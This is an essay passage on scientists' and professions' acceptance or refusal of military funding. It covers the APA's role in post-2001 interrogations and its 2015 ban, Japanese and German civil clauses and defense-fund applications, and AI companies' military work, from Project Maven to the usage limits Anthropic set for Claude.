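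The Second World War did more for the profession. Psychologists' tests helped screen more than 13 million people by 1945, and other tests picked out promising pilots and navigators. Over 500 psychologists served in uniform, many of them treating soldiers. The work also reunited the profession. In 1937 psychologists who worked outside universities had formed their own society because they thought the association cared only about professors. Working together during the war persuaded the two groups to merge, and in the decade after 1945 the association grew from about 4,000 members to 14,000.

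The military and the Veterans Administration then needed more clinicians than the universities could train. The association worried that hospitals would hire unqualified people, so it began accrediting graduate programs, certifying practitioners and pressing the states to license them. So the modern clinical profession took shape partly to meet military demand.

The Office of Naval Research also spent nearly $18 million on psychological research between 1946 and 1956. The military's share of federal spending on such research fell during the 1950s but never dropped below about a quarter, according to Hoffman and colleagues. In 1957 the association gave the Office of Naval Research a certificate of appreciation.

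Some of the money came secretly from the CIA. In 1949 a Hungarian cardinal, Jozsef Mindszenty, confessed to treason in a mechanical voice at a show trial, and the Yale psychologist Irving Janis told the Air Force that the communists had probably used electroshock and hypnosis on him. The CIA feared falling behind the communists, and between 1953 and 1963 it spent $25 million on human experiments by 185 outside researchers, often through front organizations. Charles Osgood, who had asked the CIA for support, got $192,975 through one of them for research on cultural differences. His colleagues elected him president of the American Psychological Association in 1963. Carl Rogers, a former president, did not know at first where his grant came from. The CIA drew on psychologists' published research for a 1963 interrogation handbook that discussed pain, hypnosis and drugs.

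### Drugs and advertisements

The Defense Department could also help psychologists in ways other than grants. Psychologists had long wanted the right to prescribe psychiatric drugs, which would let them compete with psychiatrists. Between 1991 and 1997 the department trained only ten psychologists to prescribe, using a curriculum that the association's staff had helped design. Government auditors found that the program cost more than employing the usual mix of psychiatrists and psychologists. But they also rated the graduates' work highly, which gave psychologists a good answer to the objection that only doctors could prescribe safely. New Mexico, Louisiana and Illinois later changed their laws to let psychologists prescribe.

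From 1991, the year the training began, until 2004, the association also refused to run the department's advertisements in its publications because the armed forces excluded gay, lesbian and bisexual people. In 2005, the Navy bought $12,400 worth of advertisements, and the association's total revenue was about $120 million. The protest thus cost the association very little and did not affect the training program or members' grants.

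### Psychologists and interrogation after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the president authorized the CIA to use what officials called enhanced interrogation techniques. They included waterboarding, slamming prisoners into walls, forcing them to hold painful positions and keeping them awake. The secretary of defense approved a similar list for the military, without waterboarding.

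Psychologists knew such methods from working at the military's SERE schools, where instructors put American troops through mock captivity to teach them how to resist if captured. James Mitchell, a former SERE psychologist, became a CIA contractor and waterboarded prisoners himself. He later described on television how he decided whether to pour the water for 10, 20 or 40 seconds. Other psychologists joined teams that advised military interrogators at Guantanamo Bay.

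Psychologists were also useful legally. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that causing psychological harm counted as torture only if the harm was significant and lasted for months or years, and the interrogator intended to cause severe mental pain. An interrogator could show he lacked that intent by "consulting with experts". A psychologist who said that a technique would do no lasting damage could therefore help protect the person using it.

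In early 2005, after press reports about Guantanamo, the association's board approved a task force on ethics and national security. Most of the task force's voting members worked for the Defense Department. They met for three days that June and produced 12 guidelines, which allowed psychologists to take part in interrogations but not in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. These limits were looser than they sound, because the government was defining torture narrowly, and everyone involved knew it. An earlier draft would have barred psychologists from techniques that intentionally caused psychological distress, though with a large loophole. Morgan Banks, the psychologist who ran the Army's SERE training, wrote the replacement language by hand and left out that bar. The board adopted the guidelines as an emergency measure less than a week after the meeting.

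Critics in the association spent the next three years trying to overturn the policy. In 2007 its governing council adopted a resolution against torture but rejected an amendment that would have limited psychologists to treating patients wherever detainees lacked basic protections (Psychiatric News, *Psychologists Adopt Resolution Updating Position on Torture*). The critics then collected more than 1,000 signatures, enough to force a mail ballot of the members. In September 2008 the members voted 8,792 to 6,157 to keep psychologists out of places where the government held people in violation of international law or the Constitution, unless the psychologists worked for the detainees or for an independent human rights group (American Psychological Association, *APA Members Approve Petition Resolution on Detainee Settings*, 2008). The turnout was the highest in the association's history, according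 to the Coalition for Ethical Psychology's *Coalition Statement on APA Referendum* (2008). The association's president, Alan Kazdin, wrote to President Bush to tell him of the new policy (Democracy Now!, 2008).

Forty-one percent of voters opposed even this resolution. It covered only unlawful settings, so a psychologist who thought Guantanamo was lawful could argue that nothing had changed.

### What the Hoffman report found

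In late 2014, after the journalist James Risen published new evidence about the association's dealings with the government, its board hired David Hoffman, a lawyer in private practice, to investigate. Hoffman's team of six lawyers reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. They could not compel anyone to talk and had no access to classified files.

They found that Stephen Behnke, the association's ethics director, had worked closely with Banks before, during and after the 2005 meeting. The two wanted guidelines that would restrict the Defense Department no more than its own rules did. For three years afterward, Behnke regularly cleared the association's positions and public statements with a senior Army psychologist and worked with military officials to defeat stricter proposals in the council. Russ Newman, who ran the association's most powerful department, also influenced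 the task force. Nobody disclosed his conflict of interest as the husband of Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantanamo.

The lawyers concluded that the officials mainly wanted to win favor with the Defense Department, which employed many psychologists and had done much for the profession. The officials also wanted good publicity and did not want to limit the growth of military psychology. They had not been bribed and were not seeking a particular grant. Security agencies, including the CIA, spent $57,254 on advertising with the association in 2006, or about one dollar in every 2,100 it took in. Hoffman and colleagues compared the department to a "rich, powerful uncle" from whom the association found it hard to be independent.

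The lawyers found no evidence that the association's officials knew of the enhanced interrogation program, and they did not conclude that the officials meant to support torture. But they did conclude that the officials had good reason to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided finding out.

### The ban and its terms

On August 7, 2015, the council voted for the ban by 156 to 1, with seven abstentions and one recusal, according to the American Psychological Association's *APA's Council Bans Psychologist Participation in National Security Interrogations* (2015). A letter from APA Division 16 (2015), the association's school psychologists, gives the count as 157 to 1 with six abstentions. According to KPBS's *Psychology Group Votes To Ban Members From Taking Part In Interrogations* (2015), the one opponent was Larry James, a retired Army colonel who had been an intelligence psychologist at Guantanamo.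 In 2007 a colleague filed an ethics complaint against James over that work, and the association's staff decided within a month to drop it.

The vote count became public because releasing it required support from only a quarter of the council. In a separate vote beforehand, 28 percent favored release and 71 percent opposed it.

Davis (2015) reproduces the full text of the ban. Psychologists may not conduct, supervise, attend or otherwise assist a national security interrogation, whether they work for the military, an intelligence agency or a contractor. They may not advise on conditions of confinement that might make an interrogation easier. They may not work at Guantanamo or at secret prisons unless they work for the detainees or an independent human rights group, or treat military personnel. The council also replaced the American government's definition of cruel treatment with the one in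 the United Nations convention against torture.

The ban has important exceptions. Psychologists may still help the police question suspects who have constitutional protections, including the right to a lawyer. They may also advise officials on general policy for gathering information humanely, as long as the advice doesn't concern a particular interrogation. The text doesn't mention grants, so a psychologist could take Defense Department money to test, on student volunteers, whether friendly questioning gets more information than threats, and publish the results for any interrogator to use.

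### Objections and attempts to change the ban

The association's military psychologists contested the investigation. Their division formed a task force to respond, according to the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report* page. Their main factual objection was that the Defense Department had already issued rules against abusing prisoners by 2005, so guidelines that matched its rules were not necessarily lax. If the critics are right, the 2005 task force did less harm than the lawyers thought. But Banks and other military members of that task force had been reluctant to declare stress positions and sleep deprivation off limits, and the objection doesn't explain why Behnke needed to hide his dealings with them.

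In 2017 Banks, Behnke, Dunivin, James and Newman sued Hoffman, his firm and the association for defamation. A judge in Washington dismissed the suit, and the appeal was still pending in 2024. No court seems to have ruled on whether the report was accurate.

Military psychologists also objected that the ban hurt detainees. The association had asked the government to withdraw psychologists from Guantanamo, and at the end of 2015 the military stopped them from doing much of their work with detainees, including therapy. In 2018 the association's council voted 105 to 57 against letting military psychologists treat detainees there again. The objection seems partly fair, since a detainee with depression gains nothing from losing a therapist. Supporters of the ban replied that detainees could hardly trust a therapist who answered to their jailers, and that military psychiatrists could still treat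 them.

The 57 votes show that the near unanimity of 2015 did not last once the question shifted from interrogation to treatment.

In 2023 the council approved practice guidelines for operational psychologists, who do mostly nonclinical work for security agencies. A critic called them "wholly inadequate" in an article for TRANSCEND, a peace network founded by Johan Galtung, the sociologist who exposed Project Camelot. Critics fear that the association is making such work respectable again, though the guidelines don't repeal the ban on taking part in interrogations. In February 2026 the council voted 146 to 5 to reaffirm its general commitment to human rights and free expression, according to the Society for Military Psychology's *February 2026 Council Summary* (2026). The ban appears to remain unchanged.

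### Why keep the money?

Psychologists kept taking defense money even though they depend on it relatively little. Health agencies pay for 74.3 percent of psychology's federally funded university research, and the Defense Department pays for 6.1 percent, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. In computer science, the department is the largest source of federal funding. Psychologists also had a strong reason to refuse the money, because investigators had told them that a serious scandal in their field grew out of their ties to the department. If scientists refuse defense money when they can afford to, we would expect psychologists to have refused it after the scandal.

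But few psychologists objected to the research itself. Between fiscal 2007 and 2015, Congress gave the Defense Department more than $730 million for research on psychological health, post-traumatic stress and brain injury. Some of the money went to other disciplines, but clinical psychologists want this sort of research funded, and refusing the money would not have helped prisoners.

Psychology kept military money more because of jobs than grants. Around 2010 the Army employed about 600 clinical psychologists, the Navy about 130 and the Veterans Administration nearly 3,400. A resolution against working for the military would have condemned many of them for treating soldiers. The ban on taking part in interrogations affected only a handful of people, most of whom had little support left by August 2015.

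Psychiatrists also treat soldiers and work in military hospitals, but they adopted a position against taking part in interrogations in 2006, nine years before psychologists did. Military employment therefore can't explain the difference. Brad Olson, a psychologist who campaigned for the 2008 ballot, told Democracy Now! that after the psychiatrists' decision, the Defense Department said it preferred psychologists for the advisory teams. Hoffman and colleagues found that officials of the psychologists' association hoped the department would give psychologists the leading role instead of psychiatrists, and the department's new policy did give them a very prominent one. Psychiatrists had less to gain from pleasing the military, because they were already doctors and could already prescribe.

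### Psychologists and anthropologists

Psychologists and anthropologists get similar shares of their research funding from defense, and both voted heavily for Humphrey in 1968, though anthropologists were more eager to leave Vietnam. So research budgets and politics don't easily explain why the American Anthropological Association asked for a civilian agency to run the Pentagon's social science program, while the psychologists' association spent those years trying to please the Pentagon.

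The people each discipline serves explain more of the difference. Anthropologists have a duty to the villagers they study, whom an army might question or kill, while clinical psychologists have a duty to their patients, who are often soldiers. Both professions tell their members to do no harm, but for a psychologist in a veterans' hospital that is a reason to work for the government. It becomes a reason to refuse only when the psychologist is dealing with a prisoner, and the ban covers that work.

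The argument from trust is also weaker in psychology. Chileans who heard about Project Camelot became suspicious of all American researchers, but a student is unlikely to avoid a memory experiment in Ohio because of Guantanamo. Therapists depend on public trust, and some told Hoffman's team that the thought of colleagues hurting prisoners made them physically sick. But there seems to be no evidence that patients stopped seeing therapists because of the scandal, so each psychologist had less reason to care what the others did.

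In a short blog comment, the consultant Gary Riccio argues that the two debates can't be compared, because anthropologists worry about influencing the people they observe, while the helping professions exist to influence people (Riccio, in *Commentary #1 on Scientific American Blog on "The Military-Psychology Complex"*). This is partly right, since therapists are expected to change their patients. But the anthropologists who opposed the Human Terrain System mostly worried that the people they interviewed would get hurt, and psychologists could share that worry.

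### Was the military tie always open and accepted?

Historians of the social sciences tend to see the interrogation scandal as part of a much longer and mostly public relationship between psychologists and the military. Joy Rohde of the University of Michigan argues that defense money has driven the growth of social science since the First World War, and that any future program has to take that long history into account, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Ethical implications of defense funding in social science* (2023). On this view, corruption among a few officials can't explain what happened in 2005, because psychologists had openly sought ties with the military for almost 90 years.

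There is strong evidence that psychologists accepted military research money. Those with Navy contracts published more than 800 journal articles in the decade after 1946. Psychologists mostly stayed out of the argument over Camelot among anthropologists and political scientists, although a psychologist, Theodore Vallance, ran the Army-funded office behind the project and was still defending it in 1972. At the time of the argument, Congress was investigating psychological tests, which took up much of the association's attention. In 1970 the association's main journal published an article praising military research. A reader complained that such research made people into better killers, and the journal printed two letters taking the author's side.

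This view needs two qualifications. First, the profession could not have accepted the CIA's grants, because the CIA hid that it was the source, even from some recipients. Second, most of the evidence of acceptance comes from people who held the contracts or ran the association, and some of them were uneasy. John Darley, a Minnesota psychologist with Navy contracts, joked in 1952 that his colleagues were like the girl in *Oklahoma!* who can't say no, and feared that the military would come to shape the discipline. Nobody seems to have asked ordinary members for their views until the 2008 ballot, which was about detention sites rather than funding.

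The long, open relationship therefore explains why psychology kept the money after 2015 better than it explains the ban. Psychologists had known about the Navy's grants and the veterans' hospitals for decades and had no reason to feel deceived about them. But they had not known that their ethics director was checking the association's statements with the Army.

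## Why did Japanese and German scientists refuse what Americans accepted?

American anthropologists and psychologists lived under the same government and through the same wars, so the contrast between them has to do with their disciplines. Comparing physicists and astronomers across countries keeps the discipline the same. Those in Japan and Germany studied the same things as their American colleagues and needed much the same instruments, but for decades many of their institutions turned down military money.

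### Vows made without an army

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, was founded in 1949. In 1950 its members declared that they would never take part in research for war. Many Japanese scientists had worked for the military until 1945, and the declaration was partly an admission of this.

Japanese scientists gave up almost nothing by refusing military money in the early postwar years, because the constitution had renounced war and Japan had no armed forces until 1954. An American physicist who refused Navy money in 1950 might have lost a laboratory.

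The first real offer of military money came from the United States Army, which paid part of the cost of an international semiconductor conference that the Physical Society of Japan hosted in Kyoto in 1966. Newspapers reported the payment in 1967. That September the society's members met and resolved that it would not accept aid from any armed forces, Japanese or foreign, or cooperate with them in any other way. The Science Council repeated its own vow a month later.

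The physicists had refused a funder outright, which American physicists have never done collectively. But the resolution applied only to the society's own activities, such as its meetings, and members could still decide which grants to take. In 1995 the society relaxed the rule to exclude only clearly military research.

### The Defense Ministry's fund

The Japanese Defense Ministry first paid directly for university research in 2015, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025). In *A New Mechanism for the Defense Ministry to Take In Dual-Use Technology* (2015), Asonuma, an official at the ministry's procurement agency, explained that the line between civilian and defense technology was blurring and that the ministry wanted good dual-use research.

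The Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency's *Explanatory Materials for the 2026 Call* (2026) describes generous terms. Outside academics choose the projects without considering whether the results could go into defense equipment. The agency promises not to restrict publication or classify results. It assigns each project a staff adviser, who may suggest changes but not impose them. The largest projects can receive ¥2 billion over five years. But researchers need their university's consent to apply, so administrators can block an application before anyone has judged it.

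In March 2017 the Science Council reaffirmed its two earlier vows. It objected that the fund "has many problems due to these governmental interventions into research", and asked for more civilian money instead. It asked universities to review the ethics of research that might count as military, but did not tell them to ban applications. It also said professional societies should consider guidelines. A year later, 46 of 135 institutions had a review system, 41 did not intend to create one, and 30 had let researchers apply, according to a *Nature* editorial that *Security and Scholarship* (Shibata and Doi, 2018) reproduces.

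The table gives the agency's figures for 2015 to 2025. The 2026 applications and awards come from *Universities and Military Research* (2026), an editorial in the regional newspaper Shinano Mainichi Shimbun, and the 2026 budget is the government's draft figure.

| Fiscal year | Budget (¥ billion) | University applications | All applications | University awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 109 | 4 |
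| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 44 | 5 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 104 | 0 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 73 | 3 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 101 | 3 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 120 | 2 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 91 | 5 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 102 | 1 |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 119 | 5 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 203 | 8 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 340 | 20 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 560 | 30 |

More than half of the first year's applications came from universities, so not all academics were following the 1950 vow. The fall in applications in 2016 doesn't look like a boycott, because applications from companies dropped even more steeply, from 29 to 10. Companies probably applied less because the fund was tiny and had accepted only nine proposals the year before.

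The figures for 2017 are much better evidence of refusal. The budget grew eighteenfold and company applications rose from 10 to 55, but university applications fell by one, and by 2019 they were down to nine. Japan Press Weekly (2019) reported that the astrophysicist Satoru Ikeuchi, a leading opponent of the fund, thought the Science Council's objection might be the reason. The timing supports his explanation. But some universities had barred their staff from applying, so the figures can't show how many individual scientists would have refused.

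Since 2022, Japanese universities have largely stopped refusing defense money. Their applications rose from 11 to 291 in four years, and their share of all applications rose from 11 to 52 percent, although the budget grew by only about a quarter. Shinshu University had refused to let staff apply because the military might use their results. It changed its policy in November 2025 and won three awards in 2026, including one for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. Eleven universities won for the first time that year. The number of applications is still small compared with the tens of thousands that Japan's main civilian grant program gets each year.

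### What the astronomers thought

The Astronomical Society of Japan argued about the fund for almost two years, and its records show members' reasons better than any vow does. Its president, Kazunari Shibata, admits he wasn't properly aware of the issue until he heard a colleague's talk in June 2017. The society then ran a series of articles and held open debates at its meetings. *Nature* wrongly reported in April 2018 that the society supported the fund, and corrected this in July after protests.

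In October 2018 the Astronomical Society of Japan emailed a questionnaire to 2,829 members and got 830 replies, or 29 percent. *Events Leading to the Astronomical Society of Japan's Statement* (Shibata, Doi and Iono, 2019) reports that 54 percent of respondents were against the fund and 46 percent were in favor. Seventy-five percent said they would not apply if they were eligible.

At least a fifth of those who answered must therefore have supported the fund without wanting its money. Some of them may have had no suitable project. The Defense Ministry's *Guide to the National Security Technology Research Promotion Fund* excludes pure research aimed only at the pursuit of truth, which covers much of astronomy. So the 75 percent is a poor measure of refusal. The 54 percent is a better guide to opinion, though still uncertain because people with strong views were probably more likely to reply.

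The split by age was much larger than the split overall. Among members in their twenties, 68 percent supported the fund. Support fell by 4 to 16 points with each decade of age, reaching 19 percent among members in their seventies. Only 31 people aged 70 or over answered the question, but the gap is too large to be chance.

Older astronomers may have been influenced by parents and teachers who remembered the war, and by the physicists' resolution, which came around the time they started their careers. They probably had few memories of the war themselves, since members in their seventies in 2018 had been small children in 1945 or not yet born. Money may also explain the age difference, because younger researchers are more likely to have temporary jobs and to need grants, while most people in their seventies have retired. The questionnaire can't separate the two explanations, but retirement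 can't be the whole reason, because support also fell steadily with age among people still of working age.

*Astronomy and the National Security* (2019), by the Astronomical Society of Japan, reports that members who would accept defense money said cuts to basic university funding had left them no choice but to apply for whatever was available. Some also thought that an institution should not stop individuals from applying. Opponents at the public debates feared that government intervention in military research would threaten academic freedom. The society stressed that astronomers should share their results with the whole world and that some Japanese scientists had actively helped the war effort.

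The debate also made members aware of how closely their work was tied to the military. The society's list of shared technologies includes infrared sensors, radio telescopes, rockets and adaptive optics. Some members doubted that anyone could write a guideline separating their work from the military's.

In the end the society adopted a statement with two points, promising to do no research that might threaten human security or world peace, and to contribute to both. Neither point mentions the Defense Ministry, and the society explained that it would not restrict members' applications. Both pacifists and astronomers who think a strong defense keeps the peace could vote for the statement. In a second survey, 59 percent of those who replied wanted to publish it as it stood and 12 percent opposed it, some of them because it avoided the question of the fund. The society's delegates had set a two-thirds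 threshold and only just reached it.

Astronomers' employers went further than their professional society. The National Astronomical Observatory barred its researchers from applying to the fund in 2016, but its leaders later considered lifting the ban, and its staff union objected. In April 2020 the observatory's parent body, the National Institutes of Natural Sciences, settled the matter by refusing the money for all its members, including the National Institute for Fusion Science, according to Japan Press Weekly's *National Institutes of Natural Sciences decides to refuse government subsidies* (2020). A young astronomer at the observatory who supported the fund therefore could not apply to it.

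### German civil clauses

German refusals mostly take the form of civil clauses, which are university commitments to civilian or peaceful research. The Allies imposed the first in 1946, when they banned military research at the reopened technical university in Berlin, which had worked on the V-2 rocket. The second, in 1956, covered a new nuclear research center at Karlsruhe, because the Allies wanted to be sure West Germany was not building a bomb.

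Many later clauses came from students and staff. Around 2010, students protesting tuition fees began to ask what research was for, and at Frankfurt they voted on a clause themselves. According to Altmann and colleagues, the protesters thought a university could not be free if a shortage of money might push it into military research.

By early 2025, 76 German universities had a civil clause, according to Science|Business' *Germany slowly rethinks defence and security research* (2025). Germany has about 400 universities and colleges, so about four out of five had none. Some clauses only commit the university to peaceful aims, while others forbid any cooperation with the military, according to Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran (2026), in *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung*. The Technical University of Darmstadt has one of the best-known clauses, but it doesn't rule out working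 with the German armed forces, which the university regards as defensive.

Even a strict clause may have cost a university little money, because the defense ministry had seldom offered it any. The ministry funded research at its own universities, at arms companies, at the German Aerospace Center and at the Fraunhofer Society, a network of applied research institutes that gets about €130 million a year for defense research. The federal research ministry, an alternative source of money for nearly everyone else, said as late as 2020 that it funded only civilian work.

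### The argument since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led politicians and some academics to question the clauses. Klaus Kappen, the technology chief of the arms company Rheinmetall, called them "a relic of the past", as The Japan Times reported. The president of Germany's engineering academy, acatech, argued that peace needs modern defense. Some lawyers also think a clause can violate the constitution, which protects a professor's freedom of research from interference by the university as well as the state.

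There is also an economic argument. Stifterverband, a company-backed association that promotes research, claims in *Sicherheits- und Verteidigungsforschung neu denken* that each euro of American defense research eventually adds €1.70 to €2.00 to the economy, while a German euro adds only €0.90. It blames the gap on poor links between laboratories, companies and the state. However, it estimated the German figure by comparing Germany with the United States on a set of indicators and scaling down the American result, rather than measuring it directly.

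Supporters of the clauses reply that military funding brings secrecy, which would especially damage German science because nearly a quarter of university staff in the natural sciences come from abroad. Altmann and colleagues add that a clause gives a university one rule for every foreign partner, whether Chinese, Turkish or American. They also point out that politicians can change the terms of a project after it has begun, so a scientist can't fully judge the consequences when accepting the money.

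In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that required universities to cooperate with the armed forces and banned civil clauses, which commit all of a university's members to civilian research. The ban had little immediate effect, because Bavarian universities had no clauses of the kind it prohibited. In March 2026 the state's constitutional court upheld the ban but struck down the duty to cooperate, according to Brosius and colleagues.

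Other states have not followed. In Bremen, the conservatives tried to remove the clause from the state's university law, but the other parties voted them down in December 2024. The Academy of Media Arts in Cologne adopted a new clause that year. At DESY, a large accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, the directors asked in 2024 whether the laboratory should still exclude military research, and some staff organized against any change.

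Germany's national bodies have moved further. In May 2025 the Wissenschaftsrat, which advises the federal and state governments on science, recommended bringing more universities into security research. The university rectors' association argued in 2024 for strictly separating civilian and military research, but in April 2026 it supported closer ties, as long as universities keep their autonomy. Brosius and colleagues, who oppose the change, complain that the rectors accepted the government's view of the threat without giving reasons.

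### Did equipment or subject matter make the difference?

Expensive equipment doesn't explain the contrast with the United States, because some of the German and Japanese institutions with the most expensive machines refused defense money. DESY runs particle accelerators and one of the world's largest X-ray sources, and its guiding principles commit it to peaceful research. Karlsruhe had nuclear reactors, and the Japanese body that refused in 2020 runs fusion experiments as well as telescopes. Their governments paid for the machines out of civilian budgets, and American physicists might have preferred that too if their own government had offered it.

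Subject matter does not explain the difference either. In 1967 Japanese physicists were appalled that the US Army had helped pay for a semiconductor conference in Kyoto. Four years later the Army was funding W. Spicer's semiconductor research at Stanford, which was no further from a weapon than the physics in Kyoto.

Equipment and subject can still influence which scientists within a country accept defense money, but they can't explain why the typical response to it in the same discipline varied so much among countries.

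### War memory, law, budgets and threat

Memory of the war best explains why the rules exist and why they cover the military as a whole. The scientists who boycotted Star Wars objected to one program, but the Japanese vows and the strictest German clauses rule out military research in general, because the people who wrote them had seen whole disciplines serve an aggressor. American physicists came out of the same war believing they had helped defeat an aggressor.

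Defeat alone does not explain the refusals, though. Italy also fought on Germany's side, and Altmann and colleagues report that it has no civil clauses, although separate institutions do its basic and military research. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, which the Germans had occupied, barred public funding for military research at civilian institutions from the 1990s until 2018. The occupiers' role in Germany and the council's early vow in Japan may have mattered as much as the memory of the war, since they turned a widely shared feeling into rules that later scientists inherited.

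Law and administration determined how often scientists had to choose whether to accept military money. Neither Japan nor West Germany had a military that funded research when the US Navy was awarding its first thousand grants. When their armed forces returned, they mostly paid other researchers. If a European or Japanese version of the Office of Naval Research had offered physicists easy money in 1950, some might have broken their vows.

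Shrinking civilian budgets, the usual explanation for Japan's recent change, fit what the astronomers said but don't fit the dates very well. Basic state funding for the national universities has been falling since 2004, a decline that Shinano Mainichi Shimbun compares to starving out a besieged castle, but applications to the fund stayed near ten a year until 2022. The fund is also too small to replace what universities have lost. Its budget is 1.4 percent of what the education ministry will spend on promoting science in 2026, according to the Finance Ministry's *Key Points of the Fiscal 2026 Education, Science and Technology Budget* (2025).

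Generational change can't explain such a fast rise in applications either. The young astronomers of 2018 are now in their late twenties and thirties and have more say in their departments, but a discipline replaces too few of its members in four years to increase applications 26-fold.

The dates fit a growing sense of threat better. Japanese universities' applications for defense money began to double every year just after the invasion of Ukraine, and the German argument started at the same time. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities 'cautiously commit' to defence research* (2026) cites both financial pressure and geopolitical instability. The German public has either moved away from strict refusal or never supported it. acatech's *Germans support new technologies and discover the benefits of AI* (2025) reports a 2025 survey in which half of respondents supported military research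 at universities if it served national defense, and only 17 percent opposed it on principle. Even among Green voters, 51 percent were in favor.

But threat alone did not produce acceptance during the Cold War. West Germany had Soviet troops on its border when it promised to keep Karlsruhe peaceful. It could make that promise because the United States was defending it, and Japan was in a similar position. Brosius and colleagues report that advocates of military research now cite doubts about the United States as an ally. If those doubts are what has changed, scientists in both countries were able to refuse defense money partly because Americans had accepted it.

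Government pressure has also played a part in Japan. In 2020 the prime minister refused without explanation to appoint six of the Science Council's nominees, and the government has since turned the council from a state body into a separate corporation. Shinano Mainichi Shimbun says this weakened resistance to the fund. It may have, but applications had already risen elevenfold by May 2025, before parliament passed the law reorganizing the council.

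In March 2026 Japan's cabinet adopted a science plan that treats research as an indispensable basis for national security, and in April it lifted most limits on arms exports, according to Akahata's *Don't Force Military Cooperation on Universities* (2026), an editorial in the Communist Party's newspaper. A scientist who accepted the fund's money because Japan's weapons were only for self-defense now has to consider that another country may use them.

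From fiscal 2027, the Defense Ministry plans to set research problems itself and hire universities to solve them. Companies would then develop the results into equipment. The ministry also wants to set up a research institute on a university campus, modeled on the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins and open only to people with security clearance, the same newspaper reports in *Weapons Research Commissioned to Universities* (2026). The newspaper opposes both plans, and parliament has not yet approved the money. Universities such as Shinshu agreed to open, basic research that anyone could publish. If the plans go ahead, they will have to decide separately about work that is neither open nor basic.

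## What will AI companies and their staff do for the military?

Japanese and German universities could refuse defense money because their governments paid for research out of civilian budgets. The leading AI companies have paying customers instead. ARPA built up the first academic AI laboratories, but the Defense Department is no longer the main funder or the main buyer of the AI that it could use in war, according to a Georgetown University report by Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*

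The military now mostly buys products from AI companies. A professor who refuses a grant declines to do research, while a company can refuse to sell or set terms for how the military uses its product. Engineers can't turn down a contract their managers signed, but they can protest, and those who quit can usually find work at a rival. Most of the early refusals in AI therefore came from staff.

### Project Maven and Google's pledge

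In 2017 the Defense Department started Project Maven to develop software that picks out objects in images, mainly drone video. Google won an 18-month contract to help. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter to the chief executive that said "Google should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google then announced that it would let the contract lapse and would not develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

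The pledge still allowed Google to sell to the armed forces, and the company said it would keep working with them on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Other companies, notably Palantir, continued work on Maven, so the Defense Department got its software anyway.

A similar protest failed at Microsoft. In 2018 some of its employees asked the company to drop its bid for a large contract to run the department's cloud computing. Brad Smith, its president, replied that Microsoft wanted to support the people who defend the country and to take part in the debate about responsible use. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019.

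In February 2025, Google deleted the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, less than seven years after adopting them. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with like-minded governments on national security. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defense agencies that November.

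A company's pledge is easier to undo than a professional society's rule. Google's managers could drop the company's pledge on their own, but only a vote of the psychologists' council can change their ban on interrogations.

### What AI professionals said in 2020

The Maven protest gave the impression that AI workers in general did not want to work for the military. Aiken and colleagues tested this in the spring of 2020. They used LinkedIn to pick people with AI skills at random from companies in six American cities, and emailed about 4,000 of them. Only 160, or 4 percent, answered.

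Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive about working on a Defense Department-funded AI project, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative. People who had worked for a company with defense contracts were more positive than the rest.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which each respondent read about one hypothetical contract that their employer might bid for. The contract's purpose varied. Of those who read about a project to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86 percent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 percent for a project to give American soldiers augmented reality headsets for combat. Across all the versions, 64 percent were willing.

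The groups were very small. The 42 percent figure represents eight people out of 19, so one more volunteer would have raised it by about five points. The gap between relief and combat is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

Nonresponse is a bigger problem, because 96 percent of the people the researchers contacted did not reply. In a pilot, leaving national defense out of the invitation made no discernible difference to the response rate, so the subject probably did not deter many people. Those who replied could still differ from those who did not, and the researchers call their results only a first step.

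Respondents' most common reason for staying away was discomfort with how the department might use their work, and their most common reason for joining was interesting problems. A majority said they would be more willing to join if the money paid only for basic research. Physicists gave similar answers in 1986, when most opposed President Reagan's missile shield but approved of basic laboratory research on it.

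The survey is also relevant to the recent change in Japan, where applications for defense money rose as the country's sense of threat grew. Among respondents who were already positive about defense work, 40 percent said that a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9 percent of those who were negative. If that holds more widely, a threat mostly increases willingness among people who were already sympathetic.

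The survey predates the invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, and respondents were asked about weather forecasts and headsets, not systems that can plan and carry out an operation. No later survey seems to have asked AI professionals the same questions.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The largest dispute so far involves Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and wanted the military's business. The company campaigns for AI safety, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues that democracies need AI to defend themselves. Most public information about the dispute comes from court records, especially the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the uncontested facts.

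American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before it cleared the company to support top secret projects. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for these customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

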